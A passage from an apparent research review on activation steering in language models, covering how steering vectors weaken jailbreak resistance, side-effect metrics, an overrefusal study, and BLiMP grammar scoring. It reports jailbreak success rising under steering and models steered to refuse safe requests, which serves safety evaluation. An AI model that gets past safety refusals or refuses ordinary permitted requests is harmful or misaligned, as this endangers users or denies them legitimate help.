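Removing the learned direction worked much better than removing the known refusal direction, and also worked against three kinds of attack not included in training. The intended effect mostly remained, averaging 105% of its original size on Qwen 7B, 88% on Qwen 14B and 113% on Llama, though it fell to about 75% on Qwen 14B when the vector was added rather than subtracted.

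The 2×2 example suggests why the known direction helps so little. Suppose the aim is to steer towards uncertainty without making the model less thorough. Removing the thoroughness direction (0, 1) from (1, 0) does nothing, since the two are already perpendicular. The direction to remove is the one that later layers turn into a change in thoroughness, which is Wᵀ(0, 1) = (−0.5, 1). Removing it from (1, 0) gives (0.8, 0.4), and

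W(0.8, 0.4) = (1, 0)

The effect on thoroughness disappears, and the effect on uncertainty is as strong as before. Rescaling the new vector to length 1 increases its intended effect by 12%. Rescaling may also partly explain why some of Li and Kasneci's vectors became stronger.

So effects with opposite signs don't rule out a separable loss of safety, but they do mean that overlap with a known safety direction is an unreliable way to find it. Ong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their matrix, where vectors with a higher cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not increase refusal more. But Li and colleagues had found that this similarity predicts how much a vector weakens resistance to jailbreaks. Both results could be right, because Ong and colleagues measured refusal on borderline requests and did not test jailbreaks.

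A single linear map can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the same direction should work for every steering vector, since Wᵀr depends only on the behaviour to protect. But Li and Kasneci's learned directions differed, with cosines from 0.24 to 0.84. Removing the average of the three Qwen 7B directions from a sycophancy vector cut the increase in successful attacks from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points, whereas removing a direction learned for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's. The optimiser may have found different solutions to the same problem, but in practice each vector needed its own direction.

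Calling the harmful component "separable" also needs some qualification. Without the constraint on the target behaviour, the optimiser reversed the intended effect of Llama's corrigibility vector. Without the constraint on harmless requests, false refusals rose by 13 points. Li and Kasneci themselves call the harmful component "tightly entangled" with the parts that produce the steering effect and appropriate refusal. The corrected vectors still had a side effect on Qwen 7B, though a welcome one, because they made the model harder to attack than it was without steering.

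Other damage can remain after the correction. Subtracting the original self-awareness vector from Qwen 14B lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by 9.5 points, and subtracting the corrected vector still lowered it by 7.9 points. CAST protects what its objectives measure, so it would protect a grammatical ability they don't measure only by chance.

Another approach is to change how the model responds to the vector. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B Chat to make similar predictions on harmless inputs with and without steering, then steered the trained model. Their best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks while remaining almost as helpful as the original model. In the terms of the example, this method changes W instead of v, so unlike ordinary steering, it requires retraining.

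### Steering only the tokens that need it

Making fewer edits can also reduce side effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B towards honesty and compassion when a system prompt told them to be dishonest or dismissive. They trained a classifier to separate good responses from bad ones, and edited a token's activation only if its projection onto the steering vector was below the classifier's decision boundary.

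They tested two such edits. One moves the projection to a fixed target, which in the main Llama experiments was 24 or 36 standard deviations above the average for good responses. The other reflects the projection across the threshold, so the edit is larger for tokens further below it. With a threshold of 3, a full reflection moves a projection from 2 to 4 or from −1 to 7, and leaves a projection of 5 unchanged. Activation capping also leaves some tokens unchanged, but it moves the others only to the threshold.

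On Llama, the honesty score was 24 out of 100 under the dishonest system prompt and 93 under an honest one. With the dishonest prompt, adding the vector to every token raised the score to 75, the fixed target to 77, and reflection to 62. Adding the vector to every token lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while reflection preserved them best. The fixed target usually preserved them too, but not when steering honesty on Llama. Many tokens from ordinary prompts were near or below the threshold in that case, so the method edited text unrelated to honesty.

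This approach makes side effects rarer without changing how they arise. Later layers transform an edit in the same way as before, so steering two behaviours can still have opposite effects on each other. Unedited tokens can also be affected, because attention can bring in information from edited ones. If every token in a test sentence is above the threshold, the model's output is identical to the unsteered model's, so a perfect score on such sentences is no evidence about text in which edits do occur.

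### How an edit could reach grammar

The same reasoning applies to a minimal pair. For "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", most of the preference margin comes from the verb. A model has an output vector for every token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activation. If "annoy" and "annoys" are single tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities is

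(u_annoy − u_annoys)·h_final

where u stands for an output vector and h_final for the final activation after rescaling. Steering changes this part of the margin only if the edit, after passing through the later layers, moves h_final along the difference between the two output vectors.

An edit could affect individual sentences without changing the average margin, for example by pushing the model towards plural verbs in general. A push of 0.5 would raise the margin for "The cats annoy" by 0.5 and lower the margin for "The cat annoys" by the same amount, so the average shift would be zero.

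Steering could also weaken the distinction between singular and plural subjects, which would reduce both margins. Adding a vector shifts both activations equally, so the difference between them stays the same at the edited layer. Any weakening has to come from later steps, such as rescaling. Removing a direction can erase part of the distinction immediately. If the difference between singular and plural activations has a cosine of 0.3 with the removed direction, about 95% of its length remains.

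Other grammatical rules rely on different information. "Ever", for example, usually needs a negative word or something similar earlier in the sentence, a requirement linguists call licensing. "Nobody has ever left" is grammatical, but "Somebody has ever left" is not. To give the grammatical sentence a higher probability, the model has to carry information from "nobody" to the position just before "ever". An edit that disrupts attention between those positions could damage licensing while leaving subject-verb agreement intact.

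Steering vectors may have little overlap with grammar, because researchers usually build them from pairs of texts that are both grammatical, and most grammatical information should cancel when they subtract one mean from the other. But the cross-effect results show that low overlap at the edited layer is weak evidence about the edit's later effects. Margin shifts measure the effect at the model's output, after the edit has passed through every later layer.

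## Which checks for side effects are in use, and what do they miss?

Researchers who check a steered model for damage mostly use perplexity, KL divergence, benchmark accuracy and a coherence score from a judge model. These measurements differ in how much compute they need and in the damage they can detect, which is one reason some studies find steering nearly harmless and others find that it severely damages the model.

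### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. For a text of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/4. Calculating perplexity takes one pass through the model per text and requires no answer key or judge.

The meaning of a perplexity score depends on which model computes it. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including an evil, a sycophantic and a humorous one, and scored the resulting text with the unsteered model. A high perplexity then means only that the unsteered model was unlikely to write the text, which is true of a good joke as well as a broken sentence. Conversely, a text stuck in a loop can get a low perplexity, because a phrase that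 has already appeared several times is easy to predict. This is presumably why Ong and colleagues combined their perplexity limit with a limit on repetition.

Izawa and colleagues found no clear correlation between perplexity and judged coherence. On Qwen, perplexity rose about as much when they suppressed a persona as when they amplified it, although coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply under amplification.

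Stock refusals can mislead too, because "I cannot answer" is perfectly fluent. Goyal and Daumé therefore measured perplexity only on replies to neutral questions.

Perplexity also averages over every token, so an isolated error barely changes it. If steering halves the probability of one token in a 100-token text and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity rises by 0.7%.

### KL divergence on unrelated text

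KL divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. With p for the unsteered probabilities and q for the steered ones, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum covers every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero if steering changes nothing and positive otherwise. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, average it over neutral sentences from Wikipedia, which takes two passes per sentence and no text generation. They compare steering vectors at strengths that give the same KL divergence, but warn that vectors matched in this way may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees.

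KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change is for the worse. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B towards traits such as honesty and power-seeking at a strength of 1 (their experiments went up to 10). They measured how probable the unsteered model's answers to a set of questions were under the steered model. Perplexity rose on almost all topics, and they concluded that steering harms performance even at small strengths.

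Their method makes this result almost inevitable. If y is an answer drawn from the unsteered model, then

E[log p(y) − log q(y)] = KL(p‖q) ≥ 0

Hao and colleagues describe their measure as an approximation to KL divergence. Any edit, even a helpful one, makes the model's old answers less probable on average, so their result is good evidence that small edits change a model's answers but weak evidence that the answers get worse.

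An average over a whole response can also hide a large change at the start. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tracks KL divergence token by token in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, steered either to comply more or to answer in JSON. The divergence was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and then quickly levelled off. Those first tokens typically determine whether a chat model refuses or complies. In a hypothetical response with a divergence of 2 on each of the first five tokens and 0.02 on each of the next 195, the average would be only 0.07.

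Changes in the probabilities of unlikely words also add little to KL divergence. In the earlier example, steering lowered the probability of "annoy" from 0.010 to 0.006 and raised that of "annoys" from 0.001 to 0.003, which reduced the preference margin from 2.3 to 0.7. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence at that position is 0.002.

### Benchmark accuracy

The two most common benchmarks in this work are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems that the model works out in writing. A program can mark both against an answer key. Multiple-choice questions take less compute, because the model only has to pick a letter.

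Cost limits how many steering vectors researchers can test. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 target concepts. They ran MMLU on all 500, but could afford to run a harder maths benchmark and a jailbreak test on only 50.

A multiple-choice score can stay high after the model can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original level for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined only after coherence had collapsed. This may be partly because they steered only the response tokens, so the model read each question without steering and the edit had little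 opportunity to disrupt a one-letter answer.

Herbster and colleagues found that MMLU was the most sensitive of their three tests of general ability. The score fell by 16 points when they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty with a fixed target. This method also edited many unrelated tokens. So MMLU can detect damage when an edit affects the computations behind the answer, but a stable score doesn't show that the model can still write.

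### Coherence scores from a judge

Researchers test the writing itself by generating responses and having a second model rate them. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate coherence from 0 to 100, weighting the possible ratings by probability as in the cross-effect matrix. This method requires generating each response in full and calling the judge once for every quality rated in it.

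The rating depends on what the judge's instructions count as coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints a widely used prompt that reserves a score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. The same prompt instructs the judge to ignore correctness and states that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. A judge could therefore give a fluent answer with an invented fact a high or low score, depending on which instruction it weights more.

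Steering can make a model invent facts before its language breaks down. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic of summaries written by 13 models. Quality dropped substantially at steering strengths above 2. The models first made up facts that suited the target, such as good news for a positive summary, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. On Llama 8B, the count of distinct two-word sequences changed more at moderate strengths than any other measure, including perplexity.

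Some scales are also too coarse to capture small errors. Yang and colleagues' judge scores fluency as 0, 1 or 2, and a response with minor issues still gets a 2, so an occasional agreement error would not lower a model's score.

Some studies give more reason to trust the judge than others. Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and found that the two were consistent, whereas Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check theirs.

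### Three kinds of specificity

Perplexity, general benchmarks and coherence scores all test whether the model still works in general. Goyal and Daumé call this general specificity, and argue that it is only one of three things a steering method should preserve. Suppose the aim is to reduce false refusals, which they call overrefusal:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. They test it with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K.
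- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up under hostile or unfamiliar inputs. Here, the model should still refuse harmful requests that come with a jailbreak prompt.

They reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering. Eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity at least partly, and none tested robust specificity.

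### The overrefusal study

Goyal and Daumé used five methods to steer four models away from overrefusal. One was the difference of means, and another used the weights of a classifier trained to separate refusals from compliance. Two methods, the supervised steering vector (SSV) and ReFT-r1, learned a vector by training the model to produce the desired responses. The fifth was Wang and colleagues' method for reducing false refusal.

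Each method used 256 training examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals so that the vector would preserve refusal of such requests. The researchers used another 100 examples to choose the layer, token position and strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with safe requests and with harmful ones. Most tests used 500 queries. The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 inputs. Training and testing each combination of model and method took 15 hours on one graphics processor.

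The table shows each model's unsteered score, with the range of changes across the five methods in brackets. The safety score is 1 minus the harmfulness score that the Llama Guard 2 classifier assigned to the responses. The last column shows the fall in jailbreak safety divided by the unsteered score.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks | Relative fall with jailbreaks |
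|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 (−0.08 to +0.03) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) | 35% to 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 (−0.29 to −0.01) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) | 8% to 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.49 (−0.08 to +0.02) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 9% to 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.00) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) | 17% to 27% |

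Safety under jailbreaks fell for all 20 combinations of model and method, while most changes in general ability and refusal of plain harmful requests were not statistically significant. A researcher who ran only the usual checks would have approved nearly all of these vectors. The training examples meant to protect refusal didn't help, since vectors built without them lost about as much jailbreak safety.

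Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on Qwen's activations, which were similar for harmless requests and for harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt. A vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests would then also push it to comply with the jailbreak requests.

The general checks caught one serious failure. SSV lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 0.29 from a baseline of 0.62, a 47% drop, and its GSM8K accuracy by 0.17 from a baseline of 0.19. Yet it reduced Qwen's jailbreak safety by only 0.05, the least of the five vectors, and raised safety on plain harmful requests, probably because a badly damaged model gives less usable answers to every request, including harmful ones. Safety tests alone could have made SSV look like the best of the five.

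"Not significant" also covers some sizeable changes. The difference of means lowered MMLU accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B by 0.07 and SSV lowered it by 0.08, or about 15% of the model's correct answers, but with 500 questions neither fall passed the test for significance. On Gemma, GSM8K could not have revealed any loss, because the unsteered model already scored 0.00. It often found the right answer but didn't put it in the required format. (More lenient marking showed little difference between the steered and unsteered models.)

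The researchers found the same pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. One question asked who won the 1994 college basketball championship, but the text supplied with it named the 1996 winner. With irrelevant texts like this, Qwen's accuracy fell by 0.17 to 0.24 from a baseline of 0.25, so with one vector it answered almost no questions correctly. This is less surprising than the jailbreak result, because relying too much on an irrelevant text is close to what the vector was built to encourage. The general checks also gave conflicting results. ReFT-r1 left Qwen's MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its perplexity-based fluency score from −3.8 to −14.8.

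Goyal and Daumé's scheme tests related behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't test general ability on them. Yang and colleagues built steering vectors from English examples and applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma 2 2B, a difference-of-means vector lowered fluency by 0.26 points on the 0-to-2 scale in English and by 0.58 in the other languages. The intended effect was about as strong in those languages as in English, so a test of efficacy would not have detected the greater loss of fluency.

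### Why studies disagree about damage

Much of the disagreement comes from steering strength. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that they prompted instead. Goyal and Daumé's results seem far better, but they tested only the best setting for each vector, while Bas and Novak averaged over all trials, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The target behaviour was usually strongest at low or moderate coefficients, and coherence fell steadily towards zero as the coefficient rose, so Bas and Novak's averages appear to include many settings that nobody would choose.

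Even a small change in strength can matter. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made Phi-3 Mini refuse more, which is the opposite of steering against overrefusal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers found a feature linked to refusal and held it at a fixed value, called the clamp value:

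| Clamp value | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe requests by 5 points but lowered accuracy by 23 points on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The model picked option C far more often than any other, and O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals of the benchmark questions. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage, so the losses weren't specific to refusal. Llama 3.1 8B showed a milder version of the same trade-off, with MMLU falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

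The method and place of the edit also matter. O'Brien and colleagues edited the sixth layer because their autoencoder trained best there, and they kept the feature active throughout. Goyal and Daumé searched every layer for the best one and edited a single token position, partly because they expected this to disturb other behaviour least. Izawa and colleagues compared several places within the same models. Editing just three attention heads (separate parts of an attention block) gave the best balance of persona and coherence in 20 of 24 tests, and editing the residual stream after the feed-forward block generally gave the worst.

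Activation capping is the most encouraging case. The cut of nearly 60% in harmful responses that Lu and colleagues achieved came with no measured loss of ability. They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts and four benchmarks:

- IFEval, with 541 problems
- a harder version of MMLU, with 1,400 questions
- GSM8K, with 1,000 problems
- EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, with 171 problems

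The last is an unusual and sensible choice, because the researchers suspected that capping might weaken a model's soft skills.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, and picked the one with the best trade-off between harmful responses and scores on these same benchmarks. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it would on new questions. Replaying several long conversations with the chosen setting also gave good results, but those tested harm more than ability. Second, capping edits an activation only when it drifts away from the assistant persona, and Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks and coding keep models close to that persona. Most of their benchmarks consist of such tasks, so they probably involve smaller edits than role-play or an emotional conversation would. The benchmarks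 are good evidence that capping leaves ordinary work intact, but they provide little evidence about other abilities, such as writing fiction.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Hao and colleagues found that judged coherence fell more slowly in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model as steering strength increased, and concluded that larger models resist damage better. But in their MMLU test at a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 70B model's score fell by 8.4% while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%. Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking of steering methods depended on the side-effect measure.

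When Yang and colleagues averaged 11 measures of side effects, no activation steering method had a stronger intended effect than their best prompting method without causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally did more damage, although some weak edits improved unrelated scores. Such an average is useful for comparing methods, but as a safety check it has the same weakness as average perplexity, because it can look good despite a serious loss on one measure.

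Apart from perplexity and KL divergence, these checks score only what a model writes or chooses, not the probabilities behind it. Goyal and Daumé note that their framework could also cover the probabilities a model gives to whole sequences, which minimal pairs use, but they leave this to future work.

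## How does a grammar suite score a model, and where can the score mislead?

A grammar suite scores a model on the probabilities it gives to sentences, so the score can reflect changes that never appear in the model's writing. The most widely used suite is BLiMP. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformer models and found that 29 of the 42 that used a benchmark used BLiMP. BLiMP scores are easy to compute, but they depend on things other than grammar, such as how the model splits words into tokens and how confident its predictions are in general.

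### What BLiMP contains

Warstadt and colleagues wrote templates for 67 paradigms, each of which tests one narrow contrast. A program then filled in each template with words from a list of over 3,000 to make 1,000 pairs. The list records the properties of every word, such as whether a verb takes an object, so that the program uses it only where it fits. The paradigms belong to 12 broader phenomena. These examples come from six of them:

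| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
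| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |

Agreement means that one word takes a form that matches another. A verb matches its subject, "that" or "those" matches its noun, and an anaphor, such as "themselves", matches whatever it refers back to.

Binding rules restrict what a pronoun can refer to. "Himself" normally has to refer to someone in its own clause, and the only candidate in that clause is Lori, which BLiMP treats as a woman's name. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that are grammatical only in certain contexts, usually ones with a negative word.

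English questions move the question phrase to the front from the place where its answer would go, such as "these bikes" in "John is fixing these bikes." An island is a part of a sentence that a phrase can't move out of. In the example, "which bikes" can move as a whole, but "which" can't move without "bikes."

To check BLiMP's labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each paradigm. The majority chose the sentence labeled grammatical in 96.4% of cases, and individual judges did so in 88.6%. A model with a perfect score would therefore agree with the labels more often than most English speakers do.

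### The preference margin

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log P(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

For a grammatical sentence g and an ungrammatical sentence u, Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, define the preference margin as

M = log P(g) − log P(u)

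Suppose the two sentences share an opening c and first differ at the critical word, which is a in the grammatical sentence and b in the ungrammatical one. The terms for c are the same in both sums, so they cancel. If r is the rest of the sentence, what remains is

M = [log p(a | c) − log p(b | c)] + [log p(r | c, a) − log p(r | c, b)]

The first bracket compares the critical words, and the second compares how well the remaining words follow them. Here is one pair with invented log-probabilities:

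| Token | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| These | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| casseroles | −9.0 | −9.0 | 0 |
| disgust / disgusts | −6.2 | −10.9 | 4.7 |
| Kayla | −8.1 | −7.6 | −0.5 |
| . | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Total | −29.3 | −33.5 | 4.2 |

With natural logarithms, a margin of 4.2 means the grammatical sentence is about 67 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. The name "Kayla" is slightly more likely after "disgusts", which lowers the margin by 0.5 for reasons that have little to do with agreement.

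The shared opening words still cancel when the model is steered, because the models used in steering research read from left to right and the same edit to the same opening produces the same probabilities. A conditional method that reads the whole sentence before deciding whether to steer could be an exception, because it might edit one sentence and not the other. The opening still matters as context. If steering makes the model stop treating "casseroles" as plural, the term for the verb will change.

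In some pairs the sentences differ early, so little of their probability cancels in the margin. "Nobody has ever left" and "Somebody has ever left" differ in their first word, so the margin includes how much more likely the model is to start a sentence with "Nobody" than with "Somebody". A steering vector that makes a model's output gloomier might raise the probability of "nobody" and increase the margin without affecting how well the model handles "ever".

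Researchers can avoid this by scoring a single word. The one-prefix method compares only the two critical words after a shared opening, such as "disgust" and "disgusts". The two-prefix method compares the probability of a shared word after two different openings, such as "ever" after "Nobody has" and after "Somebody has". Warstadt and colleagues tried all three methods on the paradigms that allow it and found similar results on average, but sometimes different results for a particular phenomenon. Transformer-XL, an older model, did much worse on binding and two kinds of agreement when they scored full sentences, apparently because the words after the critical one often reversed which sentence was more probable. Recording the two brackets separately therefore makes sense for a steering test, since a shift in the second is weaker evidence of a change in grammar.

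### Why accuracy hides damage

BLiMP's usual score is accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. If steering lowers the margin in the example from 4.2 to 1.1, the pair still counts as correct, even though the grammatical sentence has gone from 67 times as probable as the ungrammatical one to only three times.

Accuracy is least sensitive where the model does best, which is called a ceiling effect. For example, two hypothetical paradigms with normally distributed margins, a standard deviation of 3, and average margins of 6 and 2 would have accuracies of 97.7% and 74.8%. If steering lowered every margin by 1, accuracy would fall by 2.5 points in the first paradigm and 11.7 points in the second. Someone looking only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that steering disturbed the second paradigm far more.

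Some evidence suggests that the size of a margin is meaningful as well as its sign. Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2's choices were more often correct when the two log-probabilities were further apart, although this relationship was less regular in the three other models they tested.

### What probability can show about grammar

A grammatical sentence can be very improbable because it has rare words or an odd meaning, so some linguists object to using probability as a measure of grammatical knowledge. They argue that if it were a good measure, a probability threshold would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

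Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, respond with a simple theory of how text arises. A writer has a message m and expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Assume that every message has exactly one correct wording and that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε. A grammatical sentence then has roughly the probability of its message, P(m). An ungrammatical sentence comes mostly from a single error in expressing a similar message. If K different errors are possible and only one message is close enough to matter, its probability is about (ε/K) P(m). The margin is

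M ≈ log P(m) − log[(ε/K) P(m)] = log(K/ε)

With an error rate of 1% and 20 possible errors, for instance, the margin is log(2,000), or 7.6. The probability of the message has cancelled, so the margin reflects only how improbable the error is. If the two sentences suggest different messages m₁ and m₂, the margin contains an extra term:

M ≈ log(K/ε) + log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

This term can outweigh the grammatical one. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

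Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences were less similar in meaning. Pairs with larger margins also tended to have larger differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences.

They also predicted that no threshold would work well on unpaired sentences. When they pooled all the English sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The same models got about 80% of pairs right. The advantage of pairs can be larger than this difference suggests, because 75% is the upper limit across two models and five scoring formulas. Formulas that averaged over length generally did better than raw probability.

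Steering often changes what a model tends to write about, which the theory treats as a change in P(m). In a closely matched pair, that change cancels out, so a shift in the margin suggests a change related to the error itself. In a loosely matched pair, the change in topic alone could shift the margin.

However, the theory assumes that a model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution of ordinary text, and Hu and colleagues tested only base models, which haven't been trained as chat assistants. Most safety steering targets chat models. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) tested three models before and after chat training and found that BLiMP accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.5 points. So pairs seem to work on chat models too, but strong steering could push a model much further from ordinary text than chat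 training does.

### Odd sentences and easy patterns

Some of BLiMP's sentences are strange because a program filled in the templates. Warstadt and colleagues give the example "Sam ran around some glaciers", and argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. A worse case is "All convertibles weren't there existing", which BLiMP counts as grammatical. Ide and colleagues point out that it is hard to think of a situation this sentence could describe.

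Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, doubt that the implausibility cancels out, because it might interact with the rule under test. There is evidence that implausible content affects people's judgements even when they only choose between two sentences. A shift that steering causes on nonsensical sentences may not carry over to the kind of text people want from a model.

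They also criticize many paradigms as too easy. In four of the six subject-verb agreement paradigms, the verb comes right after its subject, and in all six a model could succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also trained two very simple models on speech to and around children. One predicted each word from the four words before it, and the other did the same with parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's paradigms, at least one of them beat BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same data. But simple statistics can't solve the whole suite. A similarly simple model that Warstadt and colleagues trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text got only 61.2% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%.

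This matters less for detecting damage than for measuring linguistic knowledge. If steering lowers the margins on an easy paradigm, it has still changed something it wasn't meant to change. But a good result can mislead, because a steered model could keep all its margins on pairs that test neighbouring words and still have lost some of its ability to connect words across a clause. The 1,000 pairs in a paradigm also share one structure, so they provide little evidence about other structures that depend on the same rule.

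BLiMP includes some pairs of paradigms that help show whether a model has learned a rule or just favours one word. Four paradigms test when to use "that" and when to use a question word such as "what". The models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly succeeded when the ungrammatical sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it contained a gap it shouldn't have. A model that had learned the rule should succeed in both cases. If steering raised the margins in one paradigm and lowered them in the opposite one, that would similarly suggest a general push towards one word.

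One alternative is to use pairs from linguistics papers, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend. These pairs are more varied but often much less closely matched. In one, the grammatical sentence is about apples falling onto a deck and the ungrammatical one is about a submarine. Hu and colleagues argue that loosely matched pairs can underestimate a model's grammatical knowledge. For measuring side effects, BLiMP's close matching is probably worth the odd sentences.

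### Sentences with different numbers of tokens

BLiMP matches the two sentences in a pair for length in words or set phrases, but a model may still split them into different numbers of tokens. Each extra token adds a negative term to the log-probability, so longer token sequences tend to score lower. Ide and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the grammatical sentence became longer relative to the ungrammatical one, but the correlation was weak (about −0.12). With a different set of sentences, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found no systematic link between token count and which sentences models preferred.

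A common correction is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can introduce a worse error. Suppose that the model in the earlier example splits "disgusts" into "disgust" and "s", with log-probabilities of −6.2 and −4.7. Their sum is still −10.9, so the margin doesn't change. But the ungrammatical sentence now has six tokens instead of five:

| Score | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Preferred |
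|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | −29.3 | −33.5 | Grammatical |
| Average per token | −5.86 | −5.58 | Ungrammatical |

When a word is split into two tokens, the second is usually easy to predict from the first, so it raises the word's average score. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared the singular and plural forms of verbs whose singular has two tokens and whose plural has one. After the early stages of training, the singular's average score was always higher than the plural's score.

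Whole-sentence scores also gave better results in Ide and colleagues' tests on BLiMP. Averaging over tokens lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points on all six models, and a milder correction lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Averages also depend on how each model splits words into tokens, which makes models harder to compare.

Steering avoids part of the length problem because it does not change the number of tokens in a sentence, so a fixed penalty for length cancels in the margin shift. However, steering that makes all text less probable lowers the log-probability of the longer sentence more. If it lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.2, the margin in the six-token version of the example rises by 0.2, which would look like a slight improvement in grammar. Leaving out pairs with unequal token counts, as Ueda and colleagues have proposed in general, removes this effect.

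### Temperature

A model first computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zₖ/τ)

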